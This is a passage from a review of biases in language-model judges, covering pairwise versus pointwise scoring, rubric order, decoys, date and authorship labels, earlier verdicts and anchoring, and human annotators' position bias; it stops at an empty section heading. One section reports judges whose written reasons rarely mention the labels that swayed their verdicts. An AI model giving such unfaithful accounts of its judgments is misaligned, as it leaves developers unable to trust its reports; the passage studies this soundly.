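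In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. They then added a distraction by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its facts. When they asked four open-weight judges again, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly, but in 9% when it scored each one separately from 1 to 7. They ran each comparison in both orders and combined the probabilities, so position bias is unlikely to explain the gap.

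Some of the rewritten answers may have been better, since a confident tone can improve an open-ended answer. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite to show how often any change of wording reverses a verdict. Both problems could inflate the 35%, but the separate scores came from the same rewritten answers, so they were subject to the same problems.

A coarse scale is a more serious alternative explanation. If a rewrite raises an answer from 4 to 5 and its rival already has a 5, the result is a tie, not a reversal. On pairs that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time and direct comparisons only 2% to 7%. Those ties were correct, but a judge that gave every answer a 6 would also produce them. (The paper describes the scores as probability-weighted averages, which would almost never match exactly, so it presumably counted ties after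 rounding.)

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether separate scores were stable only because they were insensitive to differences in quality. They compared a response that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, and then made the worse response more assertive. Direct comparison became much less accurate, especially when the worse response broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of separate scoring barely changed, so the scores still distinguished good responses from bad ones.

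A coarse scale probably does reduce accuracy elsewhere. On MT-Bench, where Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores, GPT-4o agreed with people on 52% of pairs when it scored the answers separately and 69% when it compared them. But a finer scale doesn't remove the advantage of comparison. For the ordinary pairs in the table, they weighted each possible score by its probability, which gives fractional scores that rarely tie. Comparison still did better by 4 to 12 points. A developer who expects the answers to compete on style therefore has a reason to score them separately, but scoring ordinary answers separately loses information.

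Comparative judges also tend to pick a winner when neither candidate is better. Agrawal and Mamidi offered three typed decision models a "no preference" option. When that option was listed last, none of the models chose it for any of the 53 pairs with neutral human helpfulness ratings.

### The order of the rubric

Even a judge that scores a single response may have to choose from a list. Many rubrics list each score with a description, and the judge must pick the line that fits. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treated this as a multiple-choice question and shuffled the lines.

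For a five-point rubric, the experiment used the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1, so each score appears in each position twice. A judge that gives a story the same score in all ten orders will therefore pick each position in two of the ten runs, or 20% of the time. A consistent departure from 20% shows a preference for a position in the list, however good or bad the stories are.

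All six judges in the experiment were open-weight models. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last line of the rubric 31% of the time and the first line 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first line, picking the last 17% of the time and the first 28%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked them about equally often (21% and 20%). Developers normally keep a rubric in one order, so nobody would notice these preferences as order effects. A preference for the last line looks like generous scoring if the list ends with 5 and harsh scoring if it ends with 1.

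Changing the number of score levels didn't remove the bias. For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest with three or five levels and larger with two or nine. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. For 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, averaging over ten orders gave a higher correlation with human ratings than asking ten times in the usual order. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the improvement.

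The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence, relevance and fluency. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria and found that a criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The gap in score between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. The judge writes the scores one after another with the earlier ones in its context, so they may act as anchors for the later ones.

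These shifts could change which answer a pipeline selects. When Xu and colleagues replaced scores from the usual rubric order with scores averaged over ten orders, the best of four candidate answers changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. These figures may overstate the effect of order. Scores from a single order are usually whole numbers, so several of the four answers will often tie for first, and averaging breaks the ties. GPT-OSS-120B, which had the weakest preference for any position, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to variation on individual items, but breaking ties would produce the same result.

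### Adding an option

In the human decoy effect, a clearly worse option draws people towards the option that beats it. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested language models for this effect by having them choose between products described by price and quality, with and without a decoy. The instruction-tuned model Flan-T5 chose the cheaper product 20 percentage points more often when the decoy should have favoured it, but chose the more expensive product 18 points less often when the decoy should have favoured that one. A decoy effect would have raised both figures. Flan-T5 seems instead to have moved towards cheaper products whenever a third one appeared.

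*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) provides clearer evidence. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six occupations. In one task, one nurse had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and another had six and three. A third candidate, the decoy, had two and five, which is worse than the first nurse on both counts but better than the second on patient care. The researchers averaged the choices over every order of the candidates.

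Adding the decoy raised the probability of choosing the candidate it was meant to help in every occupation for GPT-3.5, and in all but one for GPT-4. In the exception, mechanical engineering, the effect appeared when the decoy had the same degree as that candidate. Warning the models about decoys in the prompt didn't remove the effect. The effect violates regularity, the condition that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular. But each candidate was little more than a pair of qualifications, and a judge comparing two essays has no such clear-cut attributes to compare. Frederick and colleagues also found the effect in people mainly when the options were described with numbers.

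Tripathi and colleagues tested real responses, though not dominated ones. Two Llama 3 judges ranked responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7% to 11% of cases when the changed response came last, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. Some of these reversals could be noise, since there is no reversal rate for identical repeats to compare them with. In others, the judge could have properly used the third response to compare A and B.

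Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured the noise. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made about 300,000 calls to the typed decision model Jev. The task was classification: Jev had to match a bank customer's message, for example, to the right type of request. Each test began with two options, the correct label A and the strongest wrong label B, and then added another. If every option has a fixed value $v$ and wins in proportion to it, the denominators cancel and

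$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{v(A)}{v(B)}$$

whatever else is on the list. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The table shows how far each added option moved the log-odds between A and B in two sets of customer requests, after subtracting run-to-run noise. The last column covers all the banking items; the other figures cover only contested items, on which both labels had at least a 5% probability.

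| Added option | Typical shift in log-odds | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20–0.23 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | 5.8% |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.26–0.31 | 5.3% |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.43–0.52 | 14.7% |
| None (identical repeat) | | 1.0% |

A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. Apart from the paraphrase, it hardly mattered which option the researchers added. Even a news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability changed the top choice as often as a similar label did.

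A label similar to B took probability from B and moved Jev's log-odds towards A by 0.10, the opposite of the decoy prediction. A label similar to A had no detectable effect on average. The experiment doesn't rule out a decoy effect in Jev, because the labels were similar to A or B but not worse versions of them. Rajput and colleagues left dominated options and a direct test of regularity to future work.

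The paraphrase tests whether Jev recognizes two names for the same thing. A commuter who chooses between a car and a red bus shouldn't drive less because the company paints half its buses blue. On average, Jev gave the correct label a probability of 0.656 and the wrong one 0.344. With fixed values, a copy of the wrong label would cut the correct label's share to

$$\frac{0.656}{0.656 + 0.344 + 0.344} \approx 0.49$$

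Its actual share was 0.640. The wrong label and its paraphrase mostly split the old share, with only about a third going to the paraphrase.

Longer lists caused larger shifts. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the typical shift reached 1.02 and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option made Jev's scores almost independent of the list, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 points less accurate than an ordinary choice from the whole list. This trade-off between stable scores and accuracy on ordinary material resembles the one between scoring responses and comparing them.

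### Dates, authors and endorsements

A label can change a verdict even when the text and the alternatives stay the same. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of factual answers and pairs of stories. Below each pair they added a sentence about each text, saying, for example, that it was written "recently (in 2025)" or "a long time ago (in 1950)". They then swapped the two sentences without moving the texts.

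The paper reports how much more often a judge picked the first text when that text had the favoured label. This is a net figure, so reversals in opposite directions cancel. On the factual answers, the newer date added 30 percentage points with GPT-4o and 37 with Gemma 3 27B. On the stories, it added between 9 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 71 with Claude 3 Haiku. Labelling a story as human-written instead of machine-written added between 7 and 45 points. The label "expert" had more influence than "human" in the one comparison the paper reports, which used GPT-4o and factual answers.

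Some of this behavior may be reasonable. An explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and the prompt made correctness the criterion without instructing the judge to ignore the labels. Rejecting a story because of its age is harder to defend.

Reading the judges' written reasons is a poor way to find out whether a label affected the verdict. The reasons rarely revealed the influence. On factual answers, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, but the other four judges never did. On stories, no judge mentioned it in more than 5% of its reasons. No judge mentioned human or machine authorship in more than 2% of its reasons on either kind of text. A mention doesn't prove influence either. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual answers, yet swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points.

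Agrawal and Mamidi told their models to judge only the text, but labels still had a large effect. They attached a note to one text saying that 80% of previous readers preferred it and a note to the other saying 20%, then swapped the notes. The table compares the effect of these notes with the effect of position in three typed decision models, including Perplexity Decider, from the search company Perplexity. Both effects are changes in a text's probability of winning, in percentage points. A negative position effect means the model favours the text shown second.

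| Model and task | Effect of first position | Effect of endorsement | Choices changed by exchanging notes | Choices changed on identical repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, humour | −2.3 | 13.5 | 22% | 3% |
| Jev, helpfulness | −2.3 | 13.7 | 18% | 3% |
| Jev, summaries | −6.1 | 12.7 | 16% | 2% |
| Clef Flash, humour | 0.0 | 4.8 | 10% | 3% |
| Clef Flash, helpfulness | −0.1 | 4.4 | 10% | 3% |
| Clef Flash, summaries | 0.0 | 7.1 | 12% | 3% |
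| Perplexity Decider, humour | 4.6 | 27.8 | 40% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity Decider, helpfulness | −4.4 | 19.1 | 27% | 0% |
| Perplexity Decider, summaries | −0.4 | 22.6 | 34% | 0% |

The endorsement helped the endorsed text in every row, but the effect of position depended on the model and sometimes on the task. Clef Flash also favoured the label B on summaries but the label A, by about the same amount, on humour. Perplexity Decider gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but was the most easily influenced by readers' opinions, so a repeat test would have made it look more reliable than it was.

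Many of the changed choices made little difference to accuracy. On humour, endorsing one text lowered Perplexity Decider's agreement with people by 4.6 or 6.0 points, depending on which text was endorsed, compared with notes that didn't specify the readers' preference. Claims about authorship could have a larger effect than endorsements. On summaries, swapping the "human" and "AI" labels changed 40% of Clef Flash's choices.

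### Constructed preferences and responses to cues

A judge can react to a label and still have a fixed opinion of each text. Suppose the log-odds that it picks A over B are

$$d \pm g \pm c$$

where $d$ and $g$ are the quality difference and the order term, as before, and $c$ is a bonus for the favoured label. Moving the label changes the sign of $c$ and leaves $d$ alone. The date, authorship and endorsement results all fit this description, so they show a response to a cue and give no reason to think that the judge constructed a new preference. Rubric order is similar. Xu and colleagues fitted a model that adds a fixed preference for each place on the list to the judge's assessment of the text, and the place term improved the fit in 23 of 24 cases.

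Changing the rating scale can also shift scores while leaving preferences intact. When Agrawal and Mamidi replaced the original scales with three- and seven-level versions, Jev's average scores moved by as much as 7.6% of the scale's range. But the new scores ranked the texts almost exactly as before, with correlations of 0.96 or higher. Clef Flash's relevance rankings were less stable, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The wording of the levels changed along with their number, so either could have caused the shifts.

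Asking which text was worse instead of which was better produced a larger reversal. On 68% of the helpfulness pairs, Clef Flash chose the same text as both more and less helpful. This is probably because the model often failed to act on the word "less", not because its preference depended entirely on the question. Agrawal and Mamidi also suggest that it adapted incompletely to the reversed question. Jev and Perplexity Decider lost only about one point of agreement with people on the same task.

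The gap between scoring and comparing is better evidence for constructed preference. If a judge gave a fixed bonus for an assertive tone, the tone should help a response about as much when the judge scores it alone as when it compares it with a rival. Tripathi and colleagues found that tone mattered much more when the judge compared responses, and the coarseness of the scale doesn't seem to explain all of the difference. The hiring decoys are also hard to reconcile with fixed preferences, because adding a worse candidate shouldn't raise another's chances if the judge's values are fixed. However, that result covers only two older models and very simple candidates.

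Jev's dependence on the option list falls somewhere in between. An irrelevant news topic changed the odds between two banking requests, which it shouldn't have, so Jev's probabilities depend on the whole list. But Jev handled the paraphrase much as an evaluator with stable preferences should if it understood the two labels to mean the same thing.

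## Experiments that change what the evaluator has judged before

To test whether earlier judgements influence a verdict, researchers keep the item fixed and change what comes before it. Swapping two responses can't test this because the rest of the conversation stays the same. In some experiments the judge has already graded other items, and in others it sees an earlier score for the same item. The results so far suggest that a judge tends to rate an item more favourably after seeing poor items, but less favourably after seeing a poor earlier score for the item itself.

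### Why earlier items stay in view

Developers often have a judge grade many items in one conversation because it costs less. A prompt containing fifty documents needs only one copy of the instructions, and many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. The model's weights don't change between verdicts, so earlier items and verdicts can affect later ones only through the text the model receives. In a continuing conversation, that text includes every earlier item, its verdict and any reasons the judge gave.

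Sometimes the judge sees only the verdict from an earlier evaluation. If a system keeps revising an answer until a judge accepts it, the software may attach the previous round's score to the new version. A judge can also receive a label that another model assigned earlier in the pipeline.

### Threshold priming in batches of documents

Search-engine developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge how relevant each document is to a query. Scholer and colleagues had found that human assessors rated documents higher after seeing poor ones, an effect called threshold priming. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for the same effect.

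The researchers used 10 queries from a public test collection in which people had rated passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (containing the exact answer). For each query, they built 20 pairs of batches, and the model scored each batch in a single prompt. Both batches in a pair ended with the same four or eight passages, all rated 2 by people. These followed four or eight passages rated 3 in one batch and 0 in the other.

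GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave the final passages lower scores after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones, at all three batch sizes tested. Llama 2 70B did the same with four opening and four final passages, but showed no detectable difference with four opening and eight final passages. With eight of each, the effect weakly reversed ($p = 0.049$). The abstract's claim that the effect appeared regardless of model and batch is too strong. The effect also depended on the query. In the smallest batches, GPT-4 showed it on nine of the ten queries and a slight reversal on the other, which asked for Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation.

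This is a contrast effect, in which a verdict moves away from the items around it. The instructions defined each score in absolute terms, so a passage's neighbours should have made no difference. The experiment doesn't show whether good passages lowered the later scores, bad passages raised them, or both, because it had no version without opening passages. The model also wrote its scores one after another, so when it scored the final passages, its context contained both the earlier passages and its own scores for them. Either could have caused the contrast.

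Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling the model to adopt a personality trait, such as high agreeableness or emotional stability. They tested ten personalities on GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3, using newer queries (49 by one count in the paper, 39 by another). They compared each personality with the default prompt in eight combinations of batch length and document relevance. High agreeableness narrowed the gap between the two contexts in all eight combinations on both Llama models, but in none on GPT-3.5.

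The results show only how often a personality beat the default, not by how much, so the improvements may be too small to matter. The researchers also didn't measure accuracy, which matters because a judge that gave every document a 2 would show no priming.

### AMEL: yes-or-no verdicts after a run of others

*AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"; Temkit, 2026) added the missing comparison with a fresh context. Temkit made 84,088 calls to 12 models, asking each time whether a piece of code is ready for production, a forum comment is appropriate, or a meal is a healthy choice. Each of these three domains had 21 test items, with seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad.

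The evaluator judged every item alone and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges about other items in the same domain. The answers in the history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit built these histories from clear-cut items and gave each item the correct verdict, so a mostly-"no" history also contained mostly bad items. Each condition ran ten times.

Temkit reports an average bias score of about −0.05, and describes this as a shift of five percentage points towards the history's prevailing verdict. The summary in the project's code repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, likewise describes the effect as "assimilation, not contrast". The paper's own formula implies otherwise. It defines the bias score as

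$$BS = P(r^* \mid \text{history}) - P(r^* \mid \text{fresh context})$$

where $r^*$ is "no" for mostly-"no" and balanced histories, and "yes" for mostly-"yes" histories. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means that "no" became less likely. The table converts the scores into changes in the probability of "yes". They cover the first 11 models, and adding the twelfth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, left the overall effect size unchanged.

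| Earlier verdicts | Answer the score tracks | Bias score | Change in probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "No" | −0.107 | +10.7 points |
| Evenly split | "No" | −0.097 | +9.7 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "Yes" | +0.049 | +4.9 points |

The headline figure averages the three scores, which don't all refer to the same answer, so it doesn't show the typical size or direction of the shift. On a common scale, the histories of earlier judgments raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 8.4 points.

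Other results in the paper support this reading. One forum comment called an idea the dumbest its author had ever heard. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment as inappropriate in all ten fresh calls, then accepted it in all ten calls that followed a mostly-"no" history, a change the paper scores as −1.00. When Temkit examined the same model's token probabilities on code review, "yes" started at 13% and rose after both kinds of skewed history. A balanced history on the same items scored −0.30, which can't be a shift towards "no", because "no" was already at about 87% and could not rise that far. These checks mainly concern one small model, and for most of the others the direction of the effect is inferred from the formula.

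On this reading, any history of verdicts made "yes" more likely, and a mostly-"no" history raised the likelihood by 5.8 points more than a mostly-"yes" one. The gap was wider on the borderline items, where Temkit's regression on all 12 models implies rises of 20.7 points after mostly "no", 16.1 after an even split and 3.9 after mostly "yes". This is a contrast effect in the same direction as threshold priming. The earlier items, rather than the verdicts on them, may explain it, because models with mostly-"no" histories had also seen mostly bad items, which may have made the next one look better. Separating the two explanations would require histories with wrong verdicts, such as a run of bad code that the judge had approved, and Temkit didn't test any.

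Temkit also concludes that negative history affects verdicts more than positive history. Ignoring direction, mostly-"no" histories moved the verdict on an item 1.52 times as far as mostly-"yes" ones. But balanced histories moved verdicts almost as far as mostly-"no" ones, so the rejections themselves probably don't explain the difference. It would also appear if every history pushed verdicts towards "yes" and a run of good items partly cancelled that push.

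Earlier evaluations shift an evaluator's judgments more than other earlier conversation does. Temkit replaced a balanced history of 50 verdicts on code with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. GPT-4.1 Nano's shift fell from 30 points to 5, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 45 to 18. This shows that the presence of verdicts matters. Temkit attributes most of the shift to polarity, meaning whether the earlier verdicts were mostly positive or mostly negative, but the comparison doesn't support this because the balanced history was evenly split.

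Moving away from the fresh-context verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. GPT-4.1 Nano's 13% chance of "yes" was an average over 21 pieces of code, seven of which Temkit had labelled clearly good. Even if the model gave "yes" a 0% chance on the other 14, its average on the good ones was only 39%. By those labels, its fresh verdicts were too strict, and a history of correct verdicts may have shown it what standard to apply.

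### Uncertain items, longer histories and placement

The shift was larger on items the model was unsure about. Temkit measured uncertainty by how much the ten fresh answers varied. Where they varied most, the effect size (the average bias score divided by its standard deviation) was −0.36, compared with −0.15 where all ten agreed. In the version with 11 models, the average bias scores for the two groups were −0.127 and −0.041. There was almost no shift on clearly bad items.

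Across all items, history changed the majority answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item, history type and length. The ten fresh answers to an item agreed with one another 97% of the time on average, so chance probably explains only a small part of these changes.

A longer history had no more influence than a short one. For both kinds of skewed history, the correlation between length and bias score was below 0.03 and not significant. Temkit takes this as evidence against gradual accumulation, but a tally like the one in the belief-adjustment model can also level off early, because each consistent item adds less than the one before. The token probabilities for GPT-4.1 Nano also levelled off by five turns, but those for Llama 3.2 3B did so less cleanly.

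Temkit then tested whether the position of the skewed turns matters. Two models judged code after 50 turns, 45 balanced and five skewed towards "no". The average score was −0.36 with the skewed turns at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread out. Temkit concludes that five skewed turns are enough, wherever they appear.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because a fully balanced history had the same effect. With 50 balanced turns and the same code, the two models scored −0.30 and −0.45, an average of about −0.38. The five skewed turns seem to have added nothing, so moving them couldn't have revealed a preference for early or late turns.

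### How far to trust the AMEL figures

One person wrote all 63 test items and sorted them into good, borderline and bad. When five outside annotators sorted the code-review items, their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Code review also showed the largest shifts of the three domains, with an average score of −0.106 compared with −0.024 for meals and −0.030 for forum comments. The standard for code review may be the vaguest of the three, which would let context affect judgments more.

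The software that converted replies into "yes" or "no" couldn't classify about 7% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 30B often replied that it depends, and the software failed on 22% of Opus's replies and 28% of Qwen's. When Temkit filled in the missing answers to make the effect as small and then as large as possible, the overall effect size ranged from −0.03 to −0.32. Both extremes are unlikely, since every unclear reply would have to bias the result in the same direction, but the reported −0.17 is still less certain than the number of calls suggests.

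Comparisons between models are also rough, because each model's average combines scores that track different answers. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had averages close to −0.04, while GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B were near −0.12 and −0.13. The stronger models were probably less affected, though opposite shifts under different histories could also bring an average close to zero. Temkit describes Qwen3 4B's positive average as contrarian, even though a positive score means movement towards the answer the formula tracks.

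In the main experiment, Temkit supplied the history. In a smaller test, three models judged all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, so their own answers became the history. When the items ran from clearly good to clearly bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. Temkit suggests that the verdicts reinforced one another, but acknowledges in an appendix that the items were also getting worse, which would have led even a judge with no memory of earlier items to answer "no" more often.

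When good and bad items alternated, there was no drift, but the average bias score was −0.116, compared with −0.015 for the sorted order. Alternating the items therefore didn't restore the verdicts the models gave in a fresh context.

### An earlier score for the same item

Anchoring is people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations countries that were African. The typical estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

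Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an AI judge's scores follow an earlier score in the same way. Eight judges graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4.0 counted as acceptable. GPT-5.2 had written the texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers) to be competent but not outstanding.

The judge evaluated the same text under three conditions. In the baseline, it received only the task, the text and the rubric. In the framing condition, the prompt also included a note that the text was a revision. In the anchored condition, the note also included an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from 0 to 3.99, below the acceptance threshold, to imitate a workflow in which only rejected answers are sent back for revision.

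They attempted 192,000 evaluations and obtained 185,271 usable scores. The table compares the anchored condition with the baseline.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 points |
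| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the note, although the effect was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. The two increases in acceptance were too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Judges that start near the top of the scale have more room to fall than to rise, but this doesn't explain the whole result. Among the 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline score from 3.0 up to 4.5, 50 moved down, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points.

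Code reviews were the least affected, with an average change of −0.05 compared with about −0.3 for the other kinds of text. In AMEL, by contrast, code was the most affected. The two studies used different tasks and histories, so neither shows that code is generally harder or easier to judge independently.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the low number. The anchored note also contained an attempt count, and every prior score meant that an earlier judge had rejected the text. A judge could become stricter because of the number or because of the earlier rejection. Testing high prior scores would help separate these explanations, since anchoring predicts that high scores would raise the verdict.

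Results for GPT-4.1 were mixed on whether the value of the prior score matters. On one piece of creative writing, the average score it gave fell from 5.00 in the baseline to 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full note. Changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference, so the judge seems to have reacted to the note as a whole. On one summary, however, the score it gave rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score.

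A test with known correct labels gives clearer evidence that judges follow the content of an earlier verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 219 marketing messages into three compliance categories. In the anchored condition, the note giving the earlier verdict stated a wrong label, chosen at random from the two available. Accuracy fell 7.8 points, from 76.3% to 68.5%, while agreement with that wrong label rose 7.3 points. If the note had only confused the judge, the new errors should have split more evenly between the two wrong labels.

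Showing an evaluator an earlier wrong label can also make it less likely to correct the mistake. GPT-4.1 judged another 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of the labels when it saw no note, and 11.3% when the note included the old label. Telling it only that the message was a revision made almost no difference.

The judges could not detect that the prior scores were random. If a real evaluator had given the text 2 out of 5, that would be some evidence about its quality. But a developer who asks for a second evaluation usually wants an independent opinion, and a judge that follows the previous score is less independent, whether or not following it is reasonable.

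### Which turns count in a long conversation

A judge may also have to evaluate a whole conversation, or the record of an AI agent's work on a task, rather than a series of separate items. If it gives extra weight to the last turns, a polite ending could make it overlook an earlier failure. To test this, researchers could put the same flaw in an early or a late turn and compare the verdicts, as long as moving the flaw doesn't change how serious it is. There is little evidence of this kind for conversations, and there seems to be none for agent transcripts.

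The closest experiment is in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests audio-language models as safety judges of spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. It compares the judges' sensitivity (the share of unsafe cases they catch) and specificity (the share of safe cases they clear) between the first turn and later turns. The paper describes the differences as "practically large" and dependent on input modality. These results may not apply to quality ratings of long written dialogues.

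Two other findings about long conversations don't show how judges weight turns. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, cites a study called ADVERSA in which the reliability of judges drifted over successive rounds of an adversarial conversation, but a judge can become less reliable without giving the last turns too much weight. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for judges, cites evidence that leading models perform much worse as a conversation gets longer, but those models were taking part in the conversation, not judging it.

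*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* tests whether primacy and recency depend on asking for a judgement while presenting the evidence or only at the end. Many of the models it tested differed from people in this respect, and newer models had stronger positional biases than their predecessors. These results may not apply to conversations, where a later turn can correct an earlier one.

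## Human preference data and the reward models trained on it

Developers train many reward models on people's choices between two responses, which people see in some order. If people favour one position, that bias can enter the training data and then the reward model, even if the model takes only one response at a time as input.

### People who compare two responses

A dataset from the chip company Nvidia shows how large human annotators' position bias might be. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators, usually three to five per task, read a prompt and two responses. They scored each response on five-point scales, then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both as invalid but couldn't call a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts on each task.

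Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. The dataset has roughly 9,100 tasks (derived from the 7,118 with a clear preference), so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 2 points. Most of the difference, 3.7 points, came from tasks where annotators rated the winner only slightly better, which is where position can most easily affect a forced choice.

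Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen because stronger models wrote more of the second responses, or because the response people read last made a stronger impression. The second response also received the higher score in 39.3% of tasks when annotators rated helpfulness separately, against 33.9% for the first, as would be expected if the second responses were better. But the same annotators gave the scores and the preferences, so an order effect could have influenced both. Showing half of each task's annotators the responses in reverse order would have distinguished the two explanations without extra labels.

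Even if position caused the whole gap, the order term would be only about −0.13, or slightly larger in magnitude because clear-cut pairs dilute it. The human annotators in *LLMAdBench* leaned even less, while the AI judges in that study had order terms as large as −0.87. People therefore seem to lean less on average than many AI judges. But these are net figures, so they don't measure how often a person would reverse a verdict if the order were swapped.

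### People who rate a series

Some preference data comes from ratings of whole conversations, where early and late turns may count differently. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers exchange six messages each with a chatbot. The workers marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers used a regression to predict the final rating from the marks on each reply. Later replies generally had larger coefficients, which Smith and colleagues call a possible recency bias.

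There are at least two other explanations. Every conversation began with the worker typing "Hi!", so the first replies were often greetings that revealed little about the chatbot. Later marks may also reflect the worker's overall impression. Someone who has found four replies dull may mark down the fifth partly out of annoyance, and that mark will predict the final rating well even if the worker weighs all the replies equally. Placing the same bad reply early in some conversations and late in others would better test whether workers give later replies more weight.

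In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) controlled the order and used circles of different sizes so that the right answer was known. They showed five circles one at a time to 240 workers, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Workers rated each circle's size relative to the whole set by choosing one of ten bands. They couldn't revise earlier answers, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

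The two smallest circles received lower scores the later they appeared, while the largest received somewhat higher ones. Early scores were closer to the middle, probably because workers didn't yet know how large or small the other circles would be.

Wang and Pananjady model this with a simple rule. If the item in position $t$ ranks $r$-th from the bottom among the items so far, its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

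$$\frac{r}{t+1}$$

The first item always gets a score of 1/2, since there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets 2/3 if it is larger than the first and 1/3 if it is smaller. When all orders are equally likely, this rule provably minimizes the expected squared error in estimating each item's final rank. An order effect can therefore result from scoring items optimally before seeing them all.

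In a second experiment, 25 workers saw the five smallest of ten circles followed by the five largest, and another 25 saw the five largest twice, shuffled each time. Both groups ended with the same five circles, but the first group gave them an average score of 8.99 and the second 6.78. This is a contrast effect, like the one AI judges show after a run of good or bad documents.

Most of the contrast in the workers' ratings was correct, however, because they had to rate each circle relative to everything they were shown. By that standard, the last five circles should have averaged about 8 in the first group and 5.5 in the second. The AI judges in the threshold-priming experiment had a fixed definition for each score, so they had no such reason to adjust.

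A third experiment compared workers' scores with their memories. Fifty workers saw circles whose sizes ranked 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, with 1 the smallest. At the end, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but only 9 of those 25 had given it the higher score. The rule predicts this mistake, since it gives the first circle 1/2 and the last 2/6. When the first and last circles changed places, 47 of 50 workers got both the memory question and the scores right. Scores collected one at a time can therefore produce a ranking that the same people would reject if they compared the items directly.

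### Audits of pairwise reward models

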